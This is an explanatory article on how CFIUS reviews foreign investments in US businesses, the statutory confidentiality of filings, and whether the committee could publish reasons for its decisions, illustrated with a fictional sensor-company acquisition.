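# The confidentiality of CFIUS reviews and the absence of published decisions

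## What is CFIUS, and how does a review work?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is the US government body that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and some smaller investments and land deals, for national security risks. It can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, or refer it to the President, who alone can prohibit it. CFIUS works almost entirely out of public view because section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which gives it its powers, also forbids it to publish what companies file.

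The Secretary of the Treasury chairs the committee. The other eight regular members are the heads of the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are nonvoting members, and the Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or the agriculture industry.

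According to a chronology by the law firm Cooley, President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975. For its first thirteen years, the committee did little more than monitor foreign investment. *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) links each later expansion of the committee's powers to a concern of the time. In 1988, when Japanese firms were buying American defense suppliers, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which wrote the review process into law and let the President block an acquisition. In 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy commercial operations at six US ports, Congress established the committee itself in statute. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, passed amid concern over Chinese state-backed investment, extended the committee's authority to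 certain minority stakes and to land near military bases, and introduced the first mandatory filings.

### Whether to file

A fictional deal can show how a review works. Brennvik, a Norwegian industrial group, agrees to buy Cedar Fork Instruments, a Kansas company that makes vibration sensors. Most of the sensors go to factories, but some go to Air Force depots, where mechanics use them to catch failing engine bearings. A Norwegian family owns Brennvik, but the group also runs a plant in China with a Chinese state-owned company. CFIUS has jurisdiction over the purchase because it would give a foreign company control of a US business.

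Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals. In its published answers to common questions, CFIUS describes two kinds of mandatory filing. One covers deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer, and the buyer acquires a substantial interest in a US business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The other covers certain investments in US businesses that make or develop critical technologies, which the regulations define mainly through the government's export control lists. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can be exempt from these requirements, but a Norwegian buyer cannot. Cedar Fork's sensors are not on the relevant lists and the Norwegian state owns no part of Brennvik, so the two companies may lawfully close their deal without filing.

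The purchase would then be a non-notified transaction. CFIUS looks for these through referrals from other agencies, tips from the public, classified reporting, news stories, commercial databases and companies' own admissions, according to its annual report for 2025. Out of thousands of candidates that year, it opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. An inquiry usually starts with a letter asking for information about the deal. If the answers suggest that CFIUS has jurisdiction and that the deal may raise a security concern, it asks the companies to file. If they refuse, it can start a review without them.

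CFIUS can review a non-notified transaction at any time, and the President can order the buyer to sell what it bought. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui International to give up Jupiter Systems, an audiovisual equipment maker that it had acquired in 2020. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis points out in *CFIUS at 50* (2026) that a buyer negotiates from a weak position after closing, because it can no longer use a closing date to hurry officials and because unwinding a finished deal costs far more than accepting conditions beforehand.

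Safe harbor protects against this exposure and is the main reason companies file when they don't have to. Once CFIUS has told the parties in writing that it has concluded all action, or the President has announced that he will not intervene, neither will reopen the deal except in narrow circumstances. *Title 50—War and National Defense* of the U.S. Code allows a new review if a party gave CFIUS false or misleading material information or left material information out. It also allows one if a party materially breaches its mitigation agreement, the binding conditions on which CFIUS cleared the deal, and no other remedy is adequate. Safe harbor covers the deal, not the buyer, so if Brennvik buys a second American company next year, it will need a new safe harbor for that deal.

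Brennvik must choose between filing, which would delay the deal by a few months, and not filing, which would leave a risk of forced sale that never fully goes away. A buyer of a bakery chain might reasonably take that risk, but a buyer with a Chinese state partner and an Air Force customer probably would not, so Brennvik's lawyers advise it to file.

### Declaration or notice

The parties to a deal can file in one of two forms. A declaration is generally no more than five pages and carries no fee, and CFIUS must respond to it within 30 days. A notice is the full filing and requires, among much else, ownership charts, details of government contracts, copies of side agreements, and personal information about the buyer's directors, officers and larger shareholders. Some notices carry a fee that depends on the value of the deal.

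The declaration is cheaper than a full notice, but its possible outcomes are less satisfactory. CFIUS can clear the deal, request a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or inform the parties that it is unable to conclude action on the basis of the declaration. In the last case, CFIUS neither approves nor objects, and the companies may close the deal but without safe harbor. If CFIUS requests a notice, the companies can lose more time than the declaration saved, because they begin the longer procedure a month or more late. Kirkland & Ellis estimates that about one declaration in four now draws such a request.

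In its filing guidance, CFIUS declines to advise companies on which form to use, but it names factors they may weigh, including the technical sophistication of the business and its government contracts. It lists clearance with conditions as a possible outcome only for notices. Brennvik expects CFIUS to want conditions, so it chooses a notice.

### The review and the risk test

The companies first send CFIUS a draft notice of the deal, then a formal one. If they state formally that the deal falls within CFIUS's jurisdiction, officials must comment on the draft and accept the formal notice within ten business days of receiving each one. The review begins on the business day after Treasury staff find the notice complete and circulate it to the member agencies. From then on, the companies must answer each follow-up question within three business days unless they get an extension.

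The review lasts up to 45 days. Treasury runs it with a second lead agency, here most likely the Defense Department. The Director of National Intelligence draws on the intelligence agencies to analyze any threat the deal poses, and delivers the analysis within 30 days after the committee accepts the notice. The Director has no say in what the committee then does.

Before CFIUS can suspend a deal, impose conditions on it or refer it to the President, it must carry out an analysis with three parts. In its account of the risk framework, CFIUS gives the definitions from its regulations:

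- Threat is a function of the foreign person's intent and capability to take action that would impair national security.
- Vulnerabilities are the extent to which the nature of the US business makes national security susceptible to impairment.
- Consequences are the effects on national security that could reasonably result if the threat actor exploited the vulnerabilities.

In the Cedar Fork case, the threat depends on whether Brennvik, or its Chinese partner working through it, would want to misuse the company and could do so. The vulnerability comes from Cedar Fork itself. The Air Force may have no other supplier of these sensors, and maintenance readings might reveal how many aircraft are fit to fly. The consequences are what would follow if the buyer exploited these weaknesses, such as a halt in deliveries during a crisis or a foreign intelligence service learning the state of an aircraft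 fleet. A different buyer would change the threat but not the vulnerability, so the outcome of one sensor deal is a poor guide to the next.

The committee also needs credible evidence of the risk, and it may act only where other laws do not provide adequate authority to address that risk. If the only concern about Cedar Fork were one that existing export rules already handled, CFIUS would have to clear the purchase.

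Within those limits the committee has wide discretion, because the law fixes the form of its analysis much more firmly than the content. Section 721 lists factors for the committee to consider, such as the capacity of domestic industry to meet defense needs and the effects on critical infrastructure, but the list ends with any other factors that the President or the committee may find appropriate.

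If CFIUS members cannot agree on what to recommend, those who favor an alternative must justify it in writing. CFIUS does not publish these documents.

### Investigation, conditions and the restarted clock

Many cases end with clearance by day 45. Otherwise, CFIUS opens an investigation of up to 45 more days. It must investigate when it finds an unresolved threat to national security. It generally must also investigate when a foreign government controls the buyer, unless senior officials determine that the deal will not harm national security. In extraordinary circumstances, the Treasury can add 15 days, extending the limit to day 105. Deadlines stop running when Congress lets government funding lapse, as it did for a total of roughly four months across 2025 and 2026.

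Suppose the Defense Department is uneasy about Cedar Fork and the case goes to investigation. Officials propose a mitigation agreement under which Brennvik would guarantee sensor deliveries to the Air Force for ten years, keep maintenance data on servers in the United States, give notice before any foreign national visits the Kansas plant, and pay for an outside auditor. CFIUS lists measures of all these kinds in its 2025 report. The committee may accept such terms only if it determines that they resolve its concerns, considering whether they are likely to work and whether officials can verify and enforce them. It can also impose conditions without the parties' agreement. After closing, Treasury and at least one other agency monitor compliance, often for years. They use inspections, and violations can lead to fines.

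Negotiations like these often take longer than the review process allows. On day 85, Brennvik and the Defense Department are still arguing over who may see the sensor designs. The companies ask in writing to withdraw their notice, CFIUS approves the withdrawal, and they file a new notice. This starts a new 45-day review, and CFIUS can then investigate again. Practitioners call this "withdraw and refile", and parties can do it more than once. It happened with about a quarter of the notices filed in 2025. CFIUS can attach conditions to the withdrawal, including a refiling date and interim protections, and it tracks what the companies do until they refile.

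The companies formally make the request to withdraw and refile, sometimes for their own reasons, such as a change in the terms of the deal. More often, CFIUS reports, they do so after the committee tells them that the deal poses a national security risk. If they refused to withdraw, CFIUS would have to decide the case with that risk unresolved, and it might well refer the deal to the President. Because companies can refile, the statutory deadlines limit each round of a case but not its total length. Congress has restricted this practice for declarations. CFIUS may not request or recommend that parties refile a declaration except to correct material errors or omissions.

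If no conditions would be enough, or Brennvik rejects those offered, the companies can abandon the deal. If they don't, the committee may refer it to the President, who has 15 days to decide. He may suspend or prohibit the purchase only if he finds credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security, and judges that other laws are inadequate to prevent it. Presidents have prohibited eleven transactions, most of them in the past decade, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later president can undo a prohibition, as President Trump did after President Biden barred Japan's Nippon Steel from acquiring U.S. Steel. Trump reopened the review and reversed the order, with a national security agreement that gives the government some rights in U.S. Steel.

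### What the parties hear, and what everybody else hears

Brennvik and the Defense Department settle their differences in the second round, and the companies sign the agreement. CFIUS then writes to them that it has concluded all action under section 721, and this letter gives the deal its safe harbor. Section 721 requires the committee to notify the parties of the results at this point, but not to give its reasons. The companies and their lawyers have nonetheless learned a good deal from the questions officials asked and, above all, from the conditions they demanded.

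CFIUS states on its website that it does not publicly confirm or deny that a transaction has been notified to it, so a competitor of Cedar Fork cannot find out from the committee whether a review took place or what worried the Defense Department. The companies may announce the clearance themselves, in whatever detail they choose. The outcome has to be made public only if a case reaches the President, who must announce his decision whether or not he acts.

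If Brennvik had given up instead, outsiders would have seen a canceled acquisition and whatever explanation the companies offered. In its report for 2025, CFIUS counted ten abandoned deals among that year's notices, without naming them. It attributed three to commercial reasons and seven to security risks it could not mitigate or conditions the parties would not accept.

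## What exactly is secret, and who may be told?

CFIUS's confidentiality rests on one sentence in section 721(c). Any information or documentary material "filed with the President or the President's designee" under the section, which in practice means filed with CFIUS, is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law under which anyone may request federal records, and "no such information or documentary material may be made public."

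A FOIA exemption usually permits an agency to refuse a request but does not forbid it to grant one. The ban on publication removes that choice, so a Treasury official who thought the public would gain from reading Brennvik's notice still could not post it.

Congress wrote the confidentiality rule into the Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 and has barely changed its core since, but it has expanded the list of people CFIUS may tell. Until 2018, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, the subsection allowed disclosure only in legal proceedings and to Congress. That year's reform added other governments and anyone the parties agree to inform.

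### The four exceptions

The exception for legal proceedings covers information relevant to "any administrative or judicial action or proceeding", which includes more than lawsuits against the committee. If Brennvik broke its mitigation agreement and the government moved to fine it, officials could use the companies' own filings as evidence. The exception permits disclosure but gives nobody a right to it. When a company challenges CFIUS in court, the judges examine classified and other protected evidence without the company present and keep it under seal.

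CFIUS may also give information to Congress or to any authorized congressional committee, and other parts of section 721 require some disclosures. After clearing a deal, Treasury and the lead agency must send Congress a certified notice or, if the case went to investigation, a certified report. They may send these documents in monthly batches. The documents go to the party leaders of both chambers and to the chairs and senior minority members of the Senate banking committee, the House financial services committee and the committees that oversee the lead agency. Any of these members may then ask for a briefing. CFIUS could not cite a FOIA exemption to refuse, because agencies may not withhold information from Congress on that ground (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

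Members of Congress and their staff must follow the same confidentiality rules as CFIUS. Proprietary information that identifies a company may go only to a congressional committee that promises confidentiality, unless the company agrees otherwise in writing. The certified documents also contain little reasoning. Before 2018 each one had to identify the factors that determined the outcome. Congress then replaced that requirement, and officials now only certify that all relevant national security factors "have received full consideration".

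The exception for other governments has the strictest conditions. The information must be important to the committee's security analysis or actions, only the Treasury Secretary may authorize its release, and the Secretary may release only as much as national security requires. The recipient can be the government of an ally or partner, or "any domestic governmental entity", which is broad enough to include a state. Congress also encouraged the Secretary to set up a formal process, with regular meetings, for exchanging information with allies. If Brennvik's Chinese partner were found to be behind a bid for a British sensor company, Treasury could tell the British government what it had learned in the Cedar Fork case.

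Finally, CFIUS may disclose information to third parties when the parties to the deal have consented to share it. Brennvik and Cedar Fork might, for instance, let officials discuss the case with a bank financing the purchase.

None of the exceptions lets CFIUS publish information because the public has an interest in it, the case is old, or officials have removed the names. Congress did write an exception of this kind into section 4588 of the U.S. Code, a newer clause in the same chapter that protects filings under a separate program. That section repeats the "filed with" wording but allows the release of information, including anonymized data, when the Secretary finds that release is in the national security interest. Section 721(c) gives the Treasury Secretary no comparable power.

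### How long secrecy lasts, and the penalties for breaking it

Treasury repeats the statute's ban and its exceptions in two nearly identical *Confidentiality* sections of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 800.802 for investments in businesses and section 802.802 for land deals. Both also settle some points that the statute leaves open.

The ban on disclosure continues after CFIUS closes a case, rejects a filing or decides that it has no jurisdiction, and after companies withdraw a filing. It also continues when companies submit a declaration and never follow it with a notice. Neither the statute nor the regulations set an end date for the protection.

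Anyone who unlawfully discloses material filed with the committee also faces fines and imprisonment under a general provision of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4555(d). The clause is not limited to Treasury staff, so its wording could cover a Defense Department engineer or a congressional aide. These regulations set no comparable penalty for withholding too much, so a cautious official will stay silent when in doubt.

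The agencies on the committee include the confidentiality rule in their own procedures, sometimes awkwardly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reviews of Foreign Investment in U.S. Remain "Obscure"* quotes a 2010 Defense Department instruction under which the department's CFIUS process should be transparent "to the extent possible". But the same instruction bars the department from making public anything filed with CFIUS.

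### What CFIUS counts as filed

Everything so far concerns material that companies file, but much of what an outsider would want to read is material that CFIUS writes. On its confidentiality page, CFIUS treats both as secret. It lists seven kinds of information that it considers subject to section 721(c), and it adds that the list is not complete:

- The fact of a filing, which is why CFIUS will neither confirm nor deny one.
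- The contents of declarations and notices, including answers to follow-up questions.
- Material that companies provide before filing or without ever filing, such as draft notices and replies to inquiries about non-notified transactions.
- Mitigation agreements, and whatever the parties provide while they negotiate, carry out or answer for them.
- Internal memoranda and other CFIUS documents that discuss a deal on which the parties filed material.
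- The status and outcome of a review, including whether it has ended and whether it led to conditions.
- Reports to the President, which CFIUS also considers subject to executive privilege, the President's claim to keep advice to him confidential.

The statute clearly covers the contents of filings. Replies to inquiries about non-notified transactions are less certain, because a company that answers a letter has not obviously "filed" anything. Treasury has dealt with this in its regulations. The ban in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality* (2019) covered material "filed with the Committee", and since 2020 it has covered material "submitted or filed". The statute did not change in the same way, and *Privacy Act of 1974; Exemption* (2020), a Treasury rule about its own record systems issued later that year, still used the narrower "filed with" when it described section 721(c).

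Even the wider regulation does not cover internal memoranda, because officials do not submit or file their own analysis under these rules. CFIUS instead argues that memoranda and mitigation agreements are confidential because they are "derivative of the filing", a phrase that does not appear in section 721(c).

### Is a memo "derivative of the filing"?

The core of the argument is sound. The statute protects "information" as well as "documentary material", so a sales figure from Cedar Fork's notice stays protected when an analyst copies it into a memo. Other parts of section 721 fit this reading. The committee's investigation reports to Congress must be consistent with subsection (c), and members who receive briefings are bound by its limits. These rules would make little sense if the committee's own documents and briefings could never contain protected information.

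CFIUS goes further and treats the whole memo as protected. Yet the memo on Cedar Fork would also contain the intelligence agencies' view of Brennvik's Chinese partner, the Air Force's account of how much it needs the sensors, and the committee's judgment of the risk, none of which the companies filed. The Treasury Department says its case management system holds what the parties submitted and "other available information" about their transactions, which suggests that the two are distinct even in the committee's own files.

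Some parts of Section 721 suggest that confidentiality has limits. Its provision on lawsuits refers to "protected information in the administrative record", which makes most sense if some of the record is not protected. In 2007, Congress also ordered Treasury to publish guidance on the types of transactions that the committee had reviewed and that had raised security concerns. Officials could write this guidance only by drawing lessons from confidential cases, so Congress cannot have thought that everything derived from a filing must stay secret.

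CFIUS separately defends keeping the existence of a filing secret, arguing that it would not know of the filing if the parties had not submitted it. But the same is true of the yearly number of notices, which section 721 requires it to publish. A better defense would be that disclosing a named company's filing reveals something about that company, such as an unannounced merger, while a total does not. CFIUS also argues that announcing an outcome would reveal that somebody had filed. That reason no longer applies once Brennvik has announced its filing, so CFIUS needs another ground for refusing to disclose how the case ended.

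The wording matters because FOIA's third exemption covers records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure. According to the Justice Department's guide, such a statute can qualify by setting particular criteria for withholding or by referring to particular types of material. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3* describes a case in which the Interior Department tried to use a wildlife habitat law to withhold the locations of pygmy owl nests. The court rejected this because the law's text did not mention withholding information, and a statute must "on its face" exempt material from disclosure. Section 721(c) plainly exempts what companies file, but it has no equally plain words for what officials write.

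Other secrecy laws cover documents that the government writes itself. The law on visa records covers records that pertain to the issuance or refusal of a visa. In *Spadaro v. United States Customs and Border Protection*, a federal appeals court let the government withhold documents about a revoked visa because they "pertain to" those subjects, without needing to ask who had written them. The law on aviation security covers information that the government has "obtained or developed". If Congress had used either wording in section 721, CFIUS would have little need for the word "derivative".

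There is very little case law on the question. The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), updated in July, lists a single decision on section 721(c), *Minor v. Department of the Treasury*, from a federal trial court in South Carolina in 2021. The court did not publish its opinion in the official reports, and other courts need not follow it. The list describes the information withheld as material "filed with" the committee, which confirms that section 721(c) counts as a FOIA exemption but does not show how broadly the court read it.

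On balance, the statute's wording supports CFIUS in withholding material that repeats what a company filed or would let a reader work it out. It gives much weaker support for treating every page of analysis as secret. CFIUS can reply that filed facts and official reasoning are often hard to separate. For example, a condition that keeps maintenance data on servers in the United States reveals something about how Cedar Fork stores its data. But this is a reason to black out passages rather than withhold the whole document, and FOIA generally requires an agency to release whatever parts of a record it can reasonably separate from the exempt ones.

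A narrower reading of section 721(c) would probably lead to the release of few documents, since CFIUS notes that its memoranda may contain classified or deliberative information, and FOIA has other exemptions for both. It would matter more for what the committee may choose to publish. If the section covers all of the committee's analysis, CFIUS cannot release a reasoned decision unless Congress changes the law. If it covers only what companies filed, CFIUS could already publish some of its reasoning with the companies' information removed, and its failure to do so is partly a policy. The committee's own practice lends some support to the narrower reading, since its annual report describes the kinds of conditions it has imposed, which it can only know from individual cases.

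### What the companies may disclose, and what the law makes public

The ban does not bind the companies. Under the regulations, a party may publish anything it has itself submitted to the committee, as CFIUS confirms on its website. The Treasury Secretary or a designee may then refer to the same information in public statements. This permission does not extend to the other side's material, which the two companies will usually have covered in a contract.

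This arrangement lets the parties control the public account of a case. If a company announces its clearance but leaves out the conditions, the government may, on CFIUS's reading of the law, repeat the announcement but not disclose the conditions.

The law requires disclosure mainly when a case reaches the President, and section 721 then requires him to announce his decision but not his reasons. Until 2007 he had to send Congress a written report explaining his findings in detail, but Congress removed that duty when it introduced the present system of notices and briefings. If the committee advised him to block a deal, it reports that advice to Congress only in the classified version of its annual report. The public version must include statistics, such as the number of filings and withdrawals and how long reviews took.

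Congress requires more disclosure under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which has the Commerce Department investigate whether imports threaten national security. As the court in *CAI v Commerce* (2021) explained, the department must publish every part of its report that does not contain classified or proprietary information. These reports raise some of the same problems as CFIUS cases, since they combine company data with security judgments, but section 721 contains no similar publication requirement.

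### One clearance, seen from four places

Brennvik bought Cedar Fork after signing a mitigation agreement, so the case never reached the President and the law required no announcement. How much anyone knows about the case depends on their connection to it.

Brennvik has the clearance letter, the agreement, its own filings and every question officials asked it. It does not have the intelligence agencies' threat analysis or the committee's memoranda. It may not have seen all of Cedar Fork's submissions either, because CFIUS invites each party to mark information the other should not receive. Cedar Fork might have marked the prices it charges the Air Force, in case the sale fell through. Brennvik decides to announce that CFIUS has cleared the purchase, without mentioning any conditions. Treasury may confirm the clearance if a reporter calls.

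The Senate Armed Services Committee oversees the Defense Department, which was a lead agency, so its chair and senior minority member receive the certified report. The report states what action CFIUS took and includes a signed assurance that no security concerns remain. The two senators have to request a briefing to learn the reasons, and officials could explain there that the Air Force had no other supplier. The intelligence committees of both chambers separately receive the threat analysis. If the deal involved critical infrastructure, the two Kansas senators and the local representative would also get the report. A senator who thought a ten-year supply guarantee was too short could press the Defense Department about it in private, but section 721 would bar her from releasing the agreement.

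A reporter in Kansas sends Treasury a FOIA request for the notice, the mitigation agreement and the committee's risk analysis. Treasury refuses all three under section 721(c). If the companies had announced nothing, it would also refuse to confirm that the records existed. The reporter can sue, and Treasury would then have to justify its refusal in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* explains. She would almost certainly lose on the notice. She would have a better argument on the agreement, at least for clauses that officials drafted and that reveal nothing about the business. Her best legal argument concerns the risk analysis, which the companies did not write, but much of it is probably classified. She might win a few sentences after a long lawsuit. Asking Cedar Fork would be quicker, since the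 company is free to give her its own submissions.

Marchetti Controls, an Italian company that lost the bidding for Cedar Fork, learns the least. It may have written to CFIUS during the review to point out Brennvik's plant in China. The committee could use the tip but would not tell Marchetti whether it had any effect. Marchetti has a joint venture with a Chinese state-owned company and would like to bid for another American sensor maker, so it wants to know whether CFIUS demanded conditions from Brennvik and how heavy they were. CFIUS could tell it if Brennvik and Cedar Fork consented, but they have no reason to help a competitor. Brennvik, meanwhile, will go into its next American purchase knowing which terms the Defense Department accepted.

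## Why does CFIUS publish no decisions?

To plan its next American purchase, Marchetti, the Italian company that lost the bidding for Cedar Fork, needs to know what worried CFIUS about the deal and why the conditions were enough. It doesn't need Brennvik's ownership charts or Cedar Fork's prices, which Section 721(c) bars the committee from releasing. No law requires CFIUS to publish its reasons, and the ban on publishing filings probably covers those reasons only in part, so withholding them is at least partly a choice.

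CFIUS tends to defend the confidentiality of companies' submissions and the withholding of its own reasoning together. Its confidentiality page argues that secrecy encourages companies to file in good time and spares them commercial harm. These are good reasons to protect what companies submit, but they justify withholding the committee's reasoning only if publishing it would also discourage timely filing or cause commercial harm.

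### Would an anonymized summary break the law?

CFIUS could, for example, write a summary saying that a European manufacturer with a Chinese state partner bought the only supplier of a maintenance part for military aircraft, and that the committee required a ten-year supply guarantee and data storage in the United States.

Under CFIUS's reading of section 721(c), publishing this summary would be illegal because it derives from a filing. Publication might still be illegal under the narrower reading, in which the section covers only what companies submitted. The section protects "information", and Brennvik's Chinese partnership is still information that Brennvik filed, even if an official deletes the company's name. Section 4588, the newer secrecy clause for a separate program, expressly allows the release of anonymized data, which suggests that Congress thought such releases needed permission.

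CFIUS does publish general statements drawn from its cases. U.S. Treasury's *Guidance Concerning the National Security Review*, issued in December 2008, describes past deals involving aircraft maintenance, port terminals, semiconductors and cryptography, without naming any company. Congress had ordered that guidance, so it doesn't prove that CFIUS may publish whatever it can anonymize. The risk matrix published on July 29, 2026 is better evidence, because section 721 doesn't specifically require it. *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the matrix's eight categories, which include supply assurance, technology transfer and product integrity. CFIUS says these eight are the risks it most often identifies in its reviews. The committee evidently accepts that it may turn confidential cases into general statements, but it hasn't explained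 how specific those statements may be.

Lawyers who want more openness disagree about whether Congress would have to act. Two lawyers at the firm Morgan Lewis, in the IFLR opinion article *Cfius review needs greater transparency* (2012), proposed a short statement on each case that would name the parties and the industry and give the general rationale. They thought this would require amending the statute. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, propose publishing one kind of ruling without names, and argue that CFIUS could start under existing law. Both positions can be right, because only the first proposal names companies and so reveals that they filed. An unnamed summary no more detailed than the risk matrix would probably be lawful. One as specific as the Cedar Fork example would be legally risky unless the companies agreed to it.

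### What Congress has asked CFIUS to explain

Under its 2008 guidance, CFIUS must already write an analysis that identifies the risk and justifies the proposed conditions before it may seek a mitigation agreement. Congress added a similar risk analysis requirement to section 721 in 2018, but it does not apply when CFIUS simply clears a deal (U.S. Code, 2018). In 2025, CFIUS cleared fifteen notices, about 7%, with mitigation agreements (Pillsbury, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*). Publishing reasons for the contested cases would thus mean editing a modest number of existing documents each year, while publishing them for every clearance might mean writing hundreds of new ones.

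In *CFIUS Gone Wild*, a Georgetown law journal article, McCusker (2025) argues that general administrative law should already force CFIUS to explain itself. Courts can strike down agency action as arbitrary if the agency did not examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation. McCusker thinks CFIUS could not pass this test because it usually explains nothing to the companies or the public. But the test governs what an agency must show a judge after somebody sues. CFIUS could meet it with a sealed file, so it does not create a duty to publish.

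Congress has asked for explanations several times, mostly for its own use. The Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 banned publication of filings, but it required the President, if he decided to act against a deal, to send Congress "a detailed explanation of the findings". According to the notes in the U.S. Code (2006), Congress extended this duty in 1992 to cases where the President decided not to act, and required him to explain the factors he had considered. The report had to respect the confidentiality rule. Congress evidently saw no conflict between keeping filings from the public and getting a full explanation itself.

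The 2007 reform replaced these reports with certificates from senior officials and briefings on request. The preamble to Treasury's *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (Federal Register, 2008) presents the certificates as a way to ensure accountability. A Senate-confirmed official had to sign for a deal cleared after a review, and a Deputy Secretary or someone more senior had to sign for one cleared after an investigation. Congress could therefore see who was responsible for a clearance but learned much less about the reasons for it. The same reform also required the public guidance issued in 2008.

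In 2018 Congress added exceptions to the confidentiality rule and required the committee to publish more statistics. None of the three reforms required CFIUS to publish reasons for its decisions or barred it from doing so voluntarily.

### Does secrecy bring in more filings?

CFIUS argues mainly that it depends on companies coming forward, and that fewer would if their business secrets might become public. Treasury gave this explanation in the 2008 guidance, and CFIUS gives it today. Neither statement includes data.

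The effect of confidentiality on filings would be hard to measure. The ban on disclosure dates from 1988, the year the President gained the power to block deals, so there is no earlier period of open reviews for comparison. Congress loosened the ban slightly in 2018, but the same law created mandatory filings and expanded the committee's jurisdiction, so any later change in the number of filings could have had several causes.

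The available figures show only that most companies do not file even when secrecy is guaranteed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent Revisions to Exon-Florio National Security Reviews* quotes Treasury's statement that CFIUS reviewed less than ten percent of foreign transactions in the United States from 2005 to 2007. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that CFIUS now reviews 300 to 500 of the more than 10,000 deals within its jurisdiction each year, or at most 5%. The two estimates count different things, so they don't show a decline. A low rate also doesn't mean that secrecy has failed to encourage filing, since the buyer of a bakery chain, for example, has little reason to file. The share of risky deals that go unfiled would be a better measure, but CFIUS has not published an estimate of it.

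The argument is also weaker where filing is mandatory. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 51 mandatory filings among 140 declarations, a little over a third. These companies face penalties for not filing, so they have a reason to file even without a promise of confidentiality. But an investor who feared exposure could abandon the deal or restructure it to avoid the requirement. Heifetz and Grotto report that investors already commonly keep minority stakes below 10%, because that figure matters for CFIUS jurisdiction. A company that must file might also volunteer less in its answers if it expected them to become public.

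The other 89 declarations were voluntary, and most notices probably are too. But voluntary filers mostly want safe harbor, which CFIUS can offer without keeping its reasons secret. Publishing a paragraph about an unnamed European manufacturer would hardly have changed Brennvik's mind about filing. Less exposed companies have less to gain from safe harbor, and a small extra burden might deter some of them from filing, but CFIUS loses least when those deals go unfiled.

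Named decisions would be a more serious deterrent to filing. If CFIUS announced that it distrusted a particular buyer, governments and customers elsewhere might become suspicious of that buyer too. The committee most wants filings from companies that expect such a finding. The incentive argument therefore strongly supports keeping filings and names confidential, but only weakly supports refusing to publish anonymized reasons.

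### Publicity, intelligence and evasion

CFIUS warns that disclosure could have "a significant commercial impact on the companies involved". The danger is greatest before the deal closes, when news of a review could prompt Cedar Fork's customers to look for another supplier, or help Marchetti renew its bid. Much of this danger passes once the deal has closed or failed, so CFIUS could reduce it by waiting a year or two before publishing. Even then, a finding that names the buyer would do harm, as would a description of weaknesses that Cedar Fork still has.

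CFIUS decisions are hard to anonymize while keeping them useful. Security Debrief, a blog that called for more openness in late 2013, gave the example of a chemical plant 50 miles from downtown Chicago. Readers could easily identify the plant, but if CFIUS removed the location, the decision would no longer help anyone judge the next plant. The blog concluded that CFIUS could not usefully publish its security decisions. This is the best objection to detailed precedents, although it is weaker for common kinds of business, such as software companies that hold customer data.

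The objection that publication would reveal classified intelligence applies mainly to the threat part of the risk analysis. The Director of National Intelligence's assessment of Brennvik might reveal a source, so CFIUS could not publish it. The vulnerability and the consequences are often easier to describe, although the fact that the Air Force has only one supplier may itself be sensitive. In January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo Corp. to give up semiconductor assets it had acquired from Emcore Corp., and the government described the risks that CFIUS had found. MLex (2026) reports that these were possible access to Emcore's intellectual property and know-how, and the possible diversion of indium phosphide chips away from the United States. The description explains why the assets mattered but not why the government distrusted HieFo. Another chip buyer would learn something useful from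 it, but could not tell whether CFIUS would view that buyer the same way.

A duty to publish might also lead officials to classify more information. McCusker predicts this effect from *Ralls*, a 2014 decision in which a federal appeals court held that a company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it. She offers no evidence that it has happened, but officials would have a motive.

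Published reasons could also help a hostile investor design a deal that looks harmless. Security Debrief warns that if CFIUS precisely defined a category of deal that never affects national security, buyers would arrange their deals to fit it. The blog considers precedents less vulnerable, because the committee can always find that a new case differs from an old one. Section 721 also gives CFIUS jurisdiction over arrangements that parties design to evade review. And a government that directs many investors can learn from their cases. Chinese investors accounted for the most notices in 2025, according to Pillsbury, and each of them saw the questions and conditions in its own case. Secrecy therefore probably leaves an occasional Norwegian or Italian buyer less informed than a state with many companies in the market. Published reasons in other buyers' cases could still reveal gaps, especially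 if they explained which risks CFIUS had considered and dismissed.

CFIUS also stresses that it judges each deal on its particular facts. Its 2008 guidance warns readers not to use the document to identify which types of deals pose a risk. The warning is fair for threats, which change with the buyer and with relations between governments. It is less persuasive for vulnerabilities and conditions, because military suppliers resemble one another in important ways, and the committee could not have compiled a list of common risks and sample remedies if the same ones did not recur.

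The need for consensus also makes decisions harder to publish. Morgan Lewis, which has argued for an overhaul of the system, points out that CFIUS agencies have different priorities and must agree. They can agree on a condition without agreeing on why they need it, and a published decision would require them to agree on both. This would be hard to do within the committee's 45-day deadlines, although officials could write the public version after the case had closed.

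Confidentiality can also make CFIUS's decisions look political. *A Tale of Two Statutes* recounts that after CFIUS cleared the deal that gave Russia's state nuclear company control of Uranium One, a mining company with uranium assets in the United States, commentators could not tell whether officials had weighed better relations with Moscow against the risk. McCusker notes that during Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel, the public heard much about the political advantages of blocking the deal and very little about any security threat. Neither example shows that CFIUS decided improperly, but with no published reasons, the committee could do little to answer the suspicion that it had.

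### The proposal to publish rulings on jurisdiction

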